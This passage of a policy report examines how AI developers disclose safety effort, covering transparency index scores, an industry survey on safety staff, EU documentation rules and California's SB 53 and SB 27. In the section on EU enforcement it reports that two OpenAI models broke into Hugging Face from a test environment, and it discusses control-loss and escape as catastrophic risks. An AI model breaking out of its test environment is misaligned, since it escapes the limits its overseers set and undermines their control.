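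Effort is also weak evidence of results. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the company had not shown a matching rise in scientific output. Likewise, safety researchers with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many experiments and learn nothing from them. Critics can add that a company may relabel its work, as the change from "superintelligence alignment" to "safety efforts" showed, and ask why companies shouldn't be judged by how their models behave instead.

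Test results are hard to interpret without knowing what the developer did to produce them. Suppose two models each refuse 99 per cent of the dangerous requests in a test. One developer trained its model on thousands of requests that closely resembled those in the test, and the other used none. The second model's score is better evidence of how it will handle an unfamiliar request.

The problem is even clearer when testers find nothing wrong. If attempts to break a model are independent and equally likely to succeed, and *n* attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That upper limit is nearly 10 per cent after 30 failed attempts and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why test results need to include the number of attempts.

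This reply is convincing for effort spent on testing and fairly convincing for details of the training data, but it is a much weaker argument for publishing a total share of computing power. Knowing that a lab devotes 6 per cent of its chips to safety would not help anyone interpret a particular test score. A regulator should ask for testing hours and attempts before asking for the total share.

Disclosing total effort is most useful for research that has no results to measure yet. Nobody can test today whether a method will control a system much smarter than people, so a company working on that problem can only promise effort. OpenAI, which was already reviewing its allocation of computing power every quarter, could have made its 2023 promise checkable by publishing the amount of computing power the fifth would come from, a yearly schedule and a list of qualifying projects. The senators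 could then have compared the first year's use with the schedule instead of asking whether OpenAI still intended to keep the promise.

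## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: asking companies for effort figures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) scores companies on how much they reveal about their foundation models, the large general models that people adapt to many uses. It is probably the closest thing so far to a common form on which developers could report safety effort. In 2025, nearly two years after OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment, the researchers who run the index asked the company how it divided computing power among the teams behind its flagship model, and the published entry is "Not disclosed".

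### How the index works

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Wan and colleagues published the third edition in December 2025, and it appears to be the latest. In that edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what earns the point and an invented example answer.

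For the first edition of the index, in October 2023, the researchers searched the public documents of 10 companies. For the second, in May 2024, they asked companies to write their own reports, and 14 did. In 2025 they contacted 23 companies, but only seven agreed to write reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers prepared reports on six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public documents. They also used an AI agent, which often found material they had missed about how people use the models. It did worse on data and computing power, which tend to be covered deep inside a few technical documents.

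Two researchers score every answer separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then has a week to respond to its draft score. On average, companies clarified or corrected about 19 answers, and scores rose by nearly 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

A score therefore depends partly on how much work a company puts into the form. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the other six averaged 25. Secretive companies' reluctance to take part may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. For 59 per cent of the indicators on what goes into a model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point. Some of these companies were probably publishing the information for the first time.

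Seven companies declined to take part, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, and another that its team was too busy. Companies had four weeks to give 100 answers, with up to two more weeks on request. Two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, managed this, although it is a real burden for a small developer.

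### What the fall in scores means

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives mean scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Companies seem to have become more open and then less so, though changes in the index explain part of both the rise and the fall. The 2024 rise came largely from the switch to company reports, in which each company released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

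The test became stricter in 2025. Of its 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised and 9 were unchanged. A company could previously earn a point for clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, even in terms as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically worked on in post-training.

The mix of companies also changed. The overall mean fell by 17 points, but the average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only five or six. The rest of the drop came from companies joining or leaving the index. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22. Among the nine companies in both editions, Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, but IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72.

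Changes in a company's answers to the same question are better evidence of a real decline. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it named no provider. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had reported using 16,000 chips, but for its newer model it gave only the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours for pre-training. Wan and colleagues count Meta's change as a decline in disclosure because the number of chips is missing. But the new figure is a better measure of effort because it includes how long the chips ran.

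Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also states that "frontier labs are disclosing less". Researchers from the same Stanford institute helped create the FMTI, so this is not fully independent support. The fall in participation is easier to interpret. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies contacted wrote a report, compared with 30 per cent in 2025.

### The indicators closest to safety effort

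The table compares IBM's and OpenAI's answers on the six indicators closest to a request for effort figures. Both companies wrote their own reports, and the answers come from Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* and *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

| Indicator | What a company must disclose | IBM | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human-generated data | The five largest sources | None acquired | Not disclosed |
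| Instructions | What the company told the people who made the data | Not applicable | Not disclosed |
| Data laborer practices | Pay, main countries and protections | Not applicable | Not disclosed |
| Internal compute allocation | Each team's share of computing power | Five shares, none labelled safety | Not disclosed |
| Organisation chart | Teams, with headcounts or shares of staff | 26% of staff in model safety | Not disclosed |
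| Model cost | The total and how the company calculated it | About $10 million | Not disclosed |

The indicator on computing power is the closest to the promise OpenAI made in 2023. Its model answer allocates 15 per cent to safety, 60 per cent to pre-training, 15 per cent to post-training, and 5 per cent to infrastructure and reliability, which adds up to only 95 per cent. The model answer for the organisation chart has a similar error. It lists a team of 63 people, 24 of them in safety, but its departments add up to 71. Safety therefore makes up either 38 or 34 per cent of the staff, depending on which total is used.

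The mistakes are in invented examples, but a company that copied the format could leave some of its computing power or staff unexplained. The notes also do not define which work belongs to a safety team, the same problem that made OpenAI's promise hard to check. They require only one significant figure, so a company could report both 15 and 24 per cent as 20 per cent.

The indicator on data workers also has gaps. A company must report pay, any country with at least a quarter of the workers, and the protections in place, but need not report the number of workers or their hours. In the model answer, a team in the United States earns $20 an hour and workers in Kenya earn 15,000 shillings a month. A reader would need to know the Kenyan workers' hours to compare the two groups' pay.

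A company can also earn this point by stating that it does not know how its data workers are treated. This rule makes some sense, because a vendor may withhold the information and admitting that is better than silence. But OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for the pay of the Kenyan workers who worked on its safety filter, and a developer in that position could earn the point without finding out what the vendor paid.

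Another five indicators cover mitigations, the measures a developer takes to reduce risks. They require the developer to disclose which measures it used in post-training, which risks each one addresses, how well they work, whether outsiders can reproduce the tests and how it protects the model from theft. None requires it to disclose how much labour or computing power the measures took. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned four of these five points, as many as IBM, but none of the nine for computing power, which matches the pattern in their system cards.

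### What the companies answered

IBM reported that it used 37 per cent of its computing power for work on the mixture of training data and 17 per cent for tuning training settings. Pre-training and post-training used 16 per cent each, and 14 per cent was miscellaneous. IBM earned the point even though none of these categories is safety.

Yet 26 per cent of the staff on IBM's model team work under its director of model safety. The computing power they use must be counted in other categories, perhaps post-training or miscellaneous. Readers might conclude that IBM did no safety work if they saw only the breakdown of computing power, or that safety took a quarter of all its effort if they saw only the organisation chart. IBM gave no headcount, so the 26 per cent could mean 13 people out of 50 or 130 out of 500.

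IBM gave an unusually clear estimate of what its model cost, with $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for tuning, final pre-training and post-training. It calculated these amounts from chip-hours at an assumed market price of $2.25 per chip-hour, so readers can convert the post-training cost back into about 890,000 chip-hours. Rounding makes that figure uncertain by a few hundred thousand hours, and it covers all post-training, including work unrelated to safety. The estimate also excludes salaries, including those of safety staff.

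The index scored Granite 3.3, which it lists as IBM's flagship, but the company's figures for cost and computing power are for Granite 3.0. IBM used 832,102 chip-hours for the final training of one Granite 3.0 model and 7.7 million for developing the whole family. The second figure is about nine times the first, so two companies could appear to differ that much just because they reported different stages of development.

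Wan and colleagues also gave Writer, which sells AI to businesses, and DeepSeek the point for disclosing how they allocated computing power, but did not include either company's breakdown in their analysis. Either company could have earned the point without reporting a share for safety, as IBM did. Writer said its model cost $7 million to $8 million, with $6 million for computing power and about $1.5 million for research and development, but it did not list a category for safety.

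OpenAI earned just one of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. It earned that point by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. Anthropic earned three, all for disclosing how it acquires data, and none for computing power, its organisation chart or cost. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly".

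Anthropic later estimated that safety work took 6 per cent of its research and development compute in one week. That estimate would probably not earn the point, which requires a share for every team, but readers can learn more about safety from it than from IBM's full breakdown.

### A point for buying no labour

IBM's whole answer on human labour was "We did not acquire net new human-generated data." IBM received three points for this because the questions about instructions and working conditions then did not apply.

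The answer may well be accurate. IBM generated training examples with language models, including examples intended to make its own model less harmful. But IBM also lists RLHF as a stage of development, and it names Scale as a source of licensed data. Scale is one of the companies through which OpenAI hired contractors for InstructGPT.

These statements can all be true because the FMTI counts human data as new only if a developer acquires it specifically for the model. IBM's RLHF could therefore have used a model's judgements, or preferences that people recorded for an earlier project. In the second case, IBM's report would not include those people's hours and pay.

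These points measure whether a company has answered a question, not how much work went into making its model safe. Disclosure is of some use to customers, who can tell that IBM bought no new labour but can't tell how much OpenAI bought. The rule also makes the points easiest to earn for companies without data workers, which can answer in one sentence instead of describing workers' pay, locations and protections.

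IBM earned two more points by stating that it does not train on its customers' prompts. Without these and the three labour points, it would still lead Writer by 90 to 72. But these five points make the score a poor substitute for an effort figure. A better form would record "none" separately from a full description and include a question about whether people had labelled any of the older data.

### Why some companies disclose more

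The table shows how unevenly the 13 companies disclosed information in 2025. It gives each company's total score, its points for computing power and mitigations, and its main type of customer, as classified by Wan and colleagues.

| Company | Total of 100 | Computing power, of 9 | Mitigations, of 5 | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | 4 | Businesses |
| Writer | 72 | 9 | 2 | Businesses |
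| AI21 Labs | 66 | 2 | 3 | Businesses |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0 | 4 | Both |
| Google | 41 | 1 | 2 | Both |
| Amazon | 39 | 1 | 3 | Businesses |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0 | 4 | Both |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 1 | Both |
| Meta | 31 | 2 | 0 | Consumers |
| Alibaba | 26 | 1 | 0 | Both |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 1 | Both |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 | Consumers |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0 | Both |

Copyright suits, one of which Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, give companies a strong reason to hide their training data. Companies earned only 15 per cent of the index's points for disclosing the size, languages and other properties of that data. IBM earned all of them, but it screens out websites known to share pirated material, so it may have had less to fear. Copyright is a much weaker explanation for why companies don't disclose effort figures, because an author suing over a book would learn nothing useful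 from an annotator's hourly wage or the number of people on a safety team.

Competition explains more of the secrecy about computing power. Google argued that exact totals, combined with details of a model's design and training data, could help competitors work out its methods and help attackers find weaknesses. The scores partly support this. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power disclose the least about it. IBM and Writer, which earned every point, reported costs of about $10 million or less, so they probably had fewer secrets to protect.

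But DeepSeek earned four of the nine points for a model that attracted enormous attention from rivals, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Google's argument, like OpenAI's for GPT-4, also does little to justify withholding figures on the share of staff who work on safety.

The scores give only weak support to the idea that liability discourages companies from publishing evidence that their products are dangerous. On average, companies earned 40 per cent of the points for capabilities and 32 per cent for risks, which is a small gap. OpenAI and Google have both faced wrongful-death suits over their chatbots, according to the Future of Life Institute, but OpenAI earned three of the five points for risks and Google only one. OpenAI published results that a plaintiff could quote but withheld its organisation chart.

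The four companies that sell mainly to businesses had the highest average score, at 68 points. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies averaged 22.5. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks and can demand documents before it signs a contract. IBM advertises its models on trust and governance, so a high score also helps it sell them.

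Amazon is the exception, with 39 points despite its business customers. One company that declined to take part cited its focus on businesses as a reason not to disclose. Business customers may want this information, but they can also get it privately, under contract, without the company making it public.

Wan and colleagues attribute the differences in disclosure mainly to company choice. In each of the main groups of indicators on what goes into a model, at least one company earned none of the points and another earned 90 per cent or more. No law or market pressure forced companies to disclose, and nothing made disclosure impossible. The European Union's code of practice came out midway through the scoring, too late to have much effect. Still, "choice" mostly describes the variation that the other explanations don't account for. IBM's choice was also easier than OpenAI's would have been,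 because IBM's customers valued openness and its models were less likely to contain secrets that a leading competitor wanted.

The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index, all large and well-funded companies, scored 46 (Anthropic), 41 (Google), 39 (Amazon), 35 (OpenAI) and 31 (Meta). Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one. The researchers found no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' answers.

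The suggestion fits the totals, but the companies reached them in different ways. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, while Meta matched each of the other four members on fewer than 70. Five companies are too few to rule out coincidence. As a group, the members did worse than other companies on what goes into a model and slightly better on how it is used, where companies earn many of the points with written policies. A large company can keep a respectable score by publishing another policy, without answering the questions about effort or revealing how it spends its money.

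### The AI Safety Index asks for staff numbers

The newest AI Safety Index, from July 2026, covers safety practices as well as disclosure. Seven experts reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F, according to the Future of Life Institute.

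The accompanying survey asks about safety effort more directly than the FMTI does. It asks companies with teams focused mainly on technical safety research for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each. Companies should count each person once, under their main team, and distinguish immediate product safety, such as RLHF and preventing jailbreaks, from longer-term research.

Five of the nine companies returned the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer. Only Z.ai gave a number. It reported "10+" people on a team that works on product safety, which could mean 11 or 90. OpenAI named two leaders and listed eight areas of work, Anthropic listed several of its teams with links to their research, and Meta named its teams.

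In reply to a different question, OpenAI said that the OpenAI Foundation, its non-profit arm, had committed to investing at least $1 billion within 12 months, with "AI resilience" as a core focus, including support for independent testing and safety research. OpenAI did not say how much of the money would go to safety, and grants to outsiders don't show what the company spends on making its own models safe.

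The survey had slightly more success with a question about time. It covered the longest period of continuous access a company gave an outside tester before release, and companies could choose from five ranges, from less than a week to more than five weeks. Two chose "more than two weeks". Ranges like these leave out a lot of detail, but they are easy to compare and reveal little to a rival. They might also work for staff numbers, with choices such as 10 to 49 or 50 to 99.

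Participation in the survey has held up better than in the FMTI. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies had also answered it for the previous edition. But xAI did not return the survey in 2026, for the first time since the index began. In the 2026 edition, reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it.

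Companies also have little reason to answer the question about staff. Z.ai gave a number and received a D- overall, while Anthropic came first without giving one. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that it designed its indicators around subjects on which it could find meaningful differences between companies. This is a sensible way to grade with limited evidence, but a company can keep its staff numbers out of the grading by continuing to withhold them, as long as its rivals do the same.

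## What the European Union and California require developers to report

The European Union and California can fine developers that fail to report what the law requires. They could therefore in principle get figures that the transparency indexes could not, since an index can at most lower a company's grade for leaving a question about its safety staff blank. So far they have required few such figures. European law gives regulators access to totals for data and computing power but keeps them from the public, and California's law requires no figures on effort. A bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026 would require monthly reports on how much computing power developers use to reduce risk.

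### The European documentation form

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, places some duties on developers of general-purpose models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these duties apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Above 10<sup>25</sup>, the law treats a model as a systemic risk, one that could cause large-scale harm, and its developer has further duties. Every developer must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

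A code of practice fills in the details of the Act's requirements. The European Commission, the EU's executive, received the final version in July 2025 after a drafting process with nearly 1,000 participants (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

Most of the code's figures on effort are in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Each item is marked for one or more of three readers: the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission; national authorities; and customers who build the model into their own products. The table lists the items that relate to effort.

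| Item | What the developer records | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Main stages, methods and design choices, in about 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Data collection | How it obtained and annotated data, in about 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Data curation | Cleaning and other processing, in about 300 words | AI Office, national authorities, customers |
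| Unsuitable sources | Methods for detecting illegal or harmful material, in about 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Amount of data | Number of tokens, documents or other units | AI Office; national authorities see a rounder figure |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days | AI Office; national authorities see a range of months |
| Computing power | Operations used for training | AI Office; national authorities see only the order of magnitude |
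| Energy | Megawatt-hours used for training | AI Office, national authorities |

The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, doesn't require signatories to publish any of this information, only to consider whether they can publish some of it. Customers receive the items meant for them without asking. The AI Office must request its items, state a legal basis and ask only for what is strictly necessary for its task, and national authorities must go through the AI Office. The AI Office therefore doesn't automatically hold the same set of information for every developer.

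The data collection item comes closest to covering safety labour, because developers must include the "methods and resources used to annotate data". The form doesn't define resources, which could mean people, hours, money or software. The same 300 words must also cover how the developer obtained its data, what rights it had and how it generated artificial examples. A company could probably write that trained annotators from several vendors had ranked answers, without saying how many annotators there were or what they earned. The form's sample description of training mentions post-training on human preferences for 10 epochs (passes through the data), but not how many preferences people recorded.

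The numerical items are better designed. The sample entry for training time includes 400,000 days on Nvidia A100 chips, or 9.6 million chip-hours. The 200,000 A100-hours that OpenAI reported for part of its automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra would be about 2 per cent of a training run of that hypothetical size. Readers of system cards rarely have the total they need for such a comparison. But the form has no line for safety, so a regulator comparing two filings could tell which developer trained on more chips but not which used more of them to make its model safe.

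Even the totals may not be fully comparable yet. The Act allows the Commission to adopt detailed rules for measuring computing power and energy, and where it has not done so, each developer describes its own method. Two companies could both report a figure to two digits but include different activities in it.

The form is probably most valuable as a record, because signatories must keep each version for 10 years after the model goes on the market. No such rule protected Sama's records of its work for OpenAI. However, the rule covers only what is on the form, so it wouldn't preserve a vendor's timesheets. The documentation duties don't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose a systemic risk.

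### The public summary and the safety report

The summary of training content is the only account of training that every developer must publish. It follows a template from the AI Office that divides data by source, such as web crawling, public datasets, private datasets, user data and synthetic data. Developers give the amount of data in very broad ranges and describe in general terms how they removed illegal content. The summary mainly helps copyright holders find out whether a company may have used their work. A reader could learn from it that a company trained on its users' conversations, but not how many people labelled those conversations or how long a safety filter ran.

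Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, the developer of a model with systemic risk also sends the AI Office a model report by the time the model reaches the European market. The report explains how the developer identified and analysed the risks, what its tests found and why it considers the model safe enough to release. It must also describe the access and other resources the developer gave its own and any outside evaluators.

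This is the closest the European rules come to a disclosure of safety effort. A useful description would give the number of evaluators, the days they had and the computing power they could use. But the code sets no units, so one company might report 30 people for four weeks and another might write that its evaluators had adequate support. The chapter also commits a signatory's management to overseeing the staff, money and computing power of those responsible for managing risk, but not to reporting the amounts. The public sees only a summary of the model report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

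The drafters had considered a more quantitative approach. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained no key performance indicators, which are numerical measures of progress, and said not to expect any in the final version. It strengthened its reporting commitments instead. This made the code more flexible for a fast-changing technology, but it meant developers would report on the same subjects but not the same quantities.

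### Signatures and enforcement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral were on the first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. The code with more than 180 signatories mentioned in 2026 press reports is a separate one about labelling AI-generated material.

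The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models, order corrections and have a model withdrawn from the market (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

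The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, which Mätzler described in December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, found the office very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects developers to have their documents ready. The Commission has had little time to use its powers and has modest resources. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

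The office also depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively. The office could use those powers to collect effort figures by sending every leading developer the same questions about annotation and evaluators and asking for the answers in the same units. This would not require a new law if the office could show that it needed the figures to supervise the developers.

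### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's law on the most capable models, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition doesn't mention abandoned runs or the training of other models that help to teach the main one, both of which Casper and colleagues recommend that developers count. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Companies have to calculate their training computation to find out whether the law applies to them, but they don't have to publish the result.

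A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the developer measures dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it makes sure staff follow its procedures. The developer doesn't have to disclose how many people do this work, but it must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

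Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Most of the required contents are simple facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". That last item is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a figure for effort. A company could report the number of evaluators and the hours they worked, or just name them in a sentence.

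SB 53 gives large developers a financial reason to keep their frameworks vague, because they can face a penalty for breaking them. A company that promised to spend at least 2,000 hours attacking each model before release would be liable if it stopped at 1,500, but a breach would be much harder to prove if it had promised only to test each model appropriately. SB 53 improves on OpenAI's computing pledge by making voluntary promises enforceable, but it may also discourage companies from putting numbers in those promises.

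The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and only if a model helped with weapons, carried out an attack without human oversight, or escaped control. The reports therefore don't cover work to stop a chatbot from encouraging a distressed user towards suicide, although such work is a large part of what most people would call safety.

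Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public records law doesn't apply to any of these documents. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised totals for incidents, but the law doesn't provide for similar totals on staff, money or computing power.

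The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and far less for the leading ones. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company can also face a penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The public documents therefore have some legal weight that a survey answer lacks.

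The first reports under the law resemble the system cards companies already published, because a card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required items. Companies could comply by adding a few facts. OpenAI's account of its outside testers in the GPT-6 Astra card would seem to satisfy the requirement on third-party evaluators, even though it doesn't give their hours or headcount. The law has made it riskier to release a leading model without a card, as Google and xAI did in 2025, but it has not made the cards more informative about effort.

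### Similar laws and the Carnegie report

New York and Illinois have passed laws like California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute, a conservative think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

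*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports the approach taken in SB 53 and looks at how to put it into practice. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which public bodies can then check. This responds to what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in poor policies and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some contributors to the report have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the law. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group at OpenAI.

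The report leaves several important choices open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Of these, the level of detail matters most for effort figures. California could specify that an adequate framework includes how many staff carry it out and how long a typical assessment takes. A developer could give these figures as a description of its current practice, without promising never to change them. Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, which it would need to check such figures.

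Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the California law has no systematic way to establish whether companies comply. The state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough."

California Governor Newsom recently signed one law that sets up voluntary independent verification and another that creates a register of AI auditors from 2029, but neither requires developers to have an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In November, a state report recommended that California set minimum safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*,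 2026).

### A common floor or more paperwork

The table compares what the European Union and California require developers to report about the main kinds of safety effort, and about the totals needed to calculate safety's share.

| Effort figure | European Union | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Total training computation | Yes, for the AI Office on request | No |
| Chip-days of training | Yes, for the AI Office on request | No |
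| Size of the training data | Yes, for the AI Office on request; a broad range for the public | No |
| Annotators, their hours and pay | A description of resources, with no set figure | No |
| Resources for safety evaluators | A description for the AI Office, with no set figure | The extent of outside involvement, for the public |
| Hours of red-teaming | No set figure | No |
| Safety staff or budget | No | No |
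| Safety's share of computing power | No | No |

Supporters of legal duties can point to the first three rows. Mistral earned no points for computing power in the 2025 transparency index, yet the AI Office can now require it to hand over the figure. Meta has to document its models even though it refused to sign the code. A law also gives every company the same deadline and penalizes lying. Once companies have to collect a number, a later rule requiring them to publish it would cost them little extra.

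In SB 53, California's legislature declared a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But an analysis for the California State Assembly said that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Two companies can therefore comply fully without reporting any of the same figures.

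Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It rates SB 53 as partial on transparency because the law requires a lot of disclosure but doesn't check whether readers understand it. The rating on data is zero because SB 53 has no provisions on the origin or quality of training data. California's reports therefore omit the training-data stage, where *Deep Ignorance* reported its most useful effort figures.

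The sceptics are right about safety effort under the current texts, because the common minimum for reporting covers the size of a model but not the work of making it safe. The European form specifies units, precision and readers for figures on computing power and energy, which shows that a law can do this when its drafters want it to. They could have added a line for hours of safety testing.

### Trade secrets and cost

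For figures such as total computing power, trade secrecy is the more serious of developers' two main objections to reporting more. Both regimes make large allowances for it. EU officials who receive the documentation must keep it confidential. SB 53 lets a company redact whatever it needs to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The law has no procedure for approving redactions in advance, so an investigator might discover an unjustified one only much later.

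The European form contains a better compromise. The AI Office gets the number of days spent on training, while national authorities get only one of four ranges. For computing power, the authorities get only the order of magnitude. The public could get a third version with even coarser figures, like the ranges in the AI Safety Index survey. A hospital could then distinguish a company that spent between 1,000 and 10,000 hours on red-teaming from one that spent fewer than 100.

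Secrecy also makes it harder for the regulator to catch errors. If only the AI Office sees a figure, no journalist or former employee can notice that it is wrong, so the office's small staff would have to find errors on their own. Confidential reporting still suits exact figures, but it works best alongside a less precise public version.

The complaint about cost strongly influenced California's legislation. SB 53 replaced an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI's Jason Kwon warned that SB 1047 would "threaten growth" and drive engineers out of the state, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, calling its requirements too stringent. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reported that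 SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

Defenders of the narrower law see this as an advantage. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment, while rigid technical requirements would not. That is a fair argument against fixing how a company must test its models, but a much weaker one against asking how long it spent, since a company can count the hours even if it changes its methods every month.

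Writing the reports takes companies little work. The suggested lengths on the European form add up to about 3,000 words, a small fraction of a modern system card. Gathering the numbers takes more work, especially when they come from vendors, and would be a burden for a start-up. California limits its heavier duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford the work. Companies that must report to California, New York, Illinois and the European Union at once have a stronger complaint, because each regime has its own documents and deadlines. Common definitions would reduce that work and make the answers comparable.

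### A bill that would require a safety share

On 7 December 2026, the California senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would require the largest developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Independent verifiers would check the reports. The bill would also let the state set a minimum share for reducing risk and limit the share for research.

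These are almost the same three categories as in Gan's economic model. Reporting them would produce a regular series of the kind of figure that Anthropic published for one week in July. Outsiders could have used such a record to check whether OpenAI kept its 2023 promise.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) advised one of the organisations behind the bill and want it to pass. But they warn in *Analyzing SB 27* that each developer could choose its own method of measuring computing power, and could assign work to chips in the way that makes its research share look smallest. A company with many types of chip would have more ways to do this. Independent verification would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the first limits on research.

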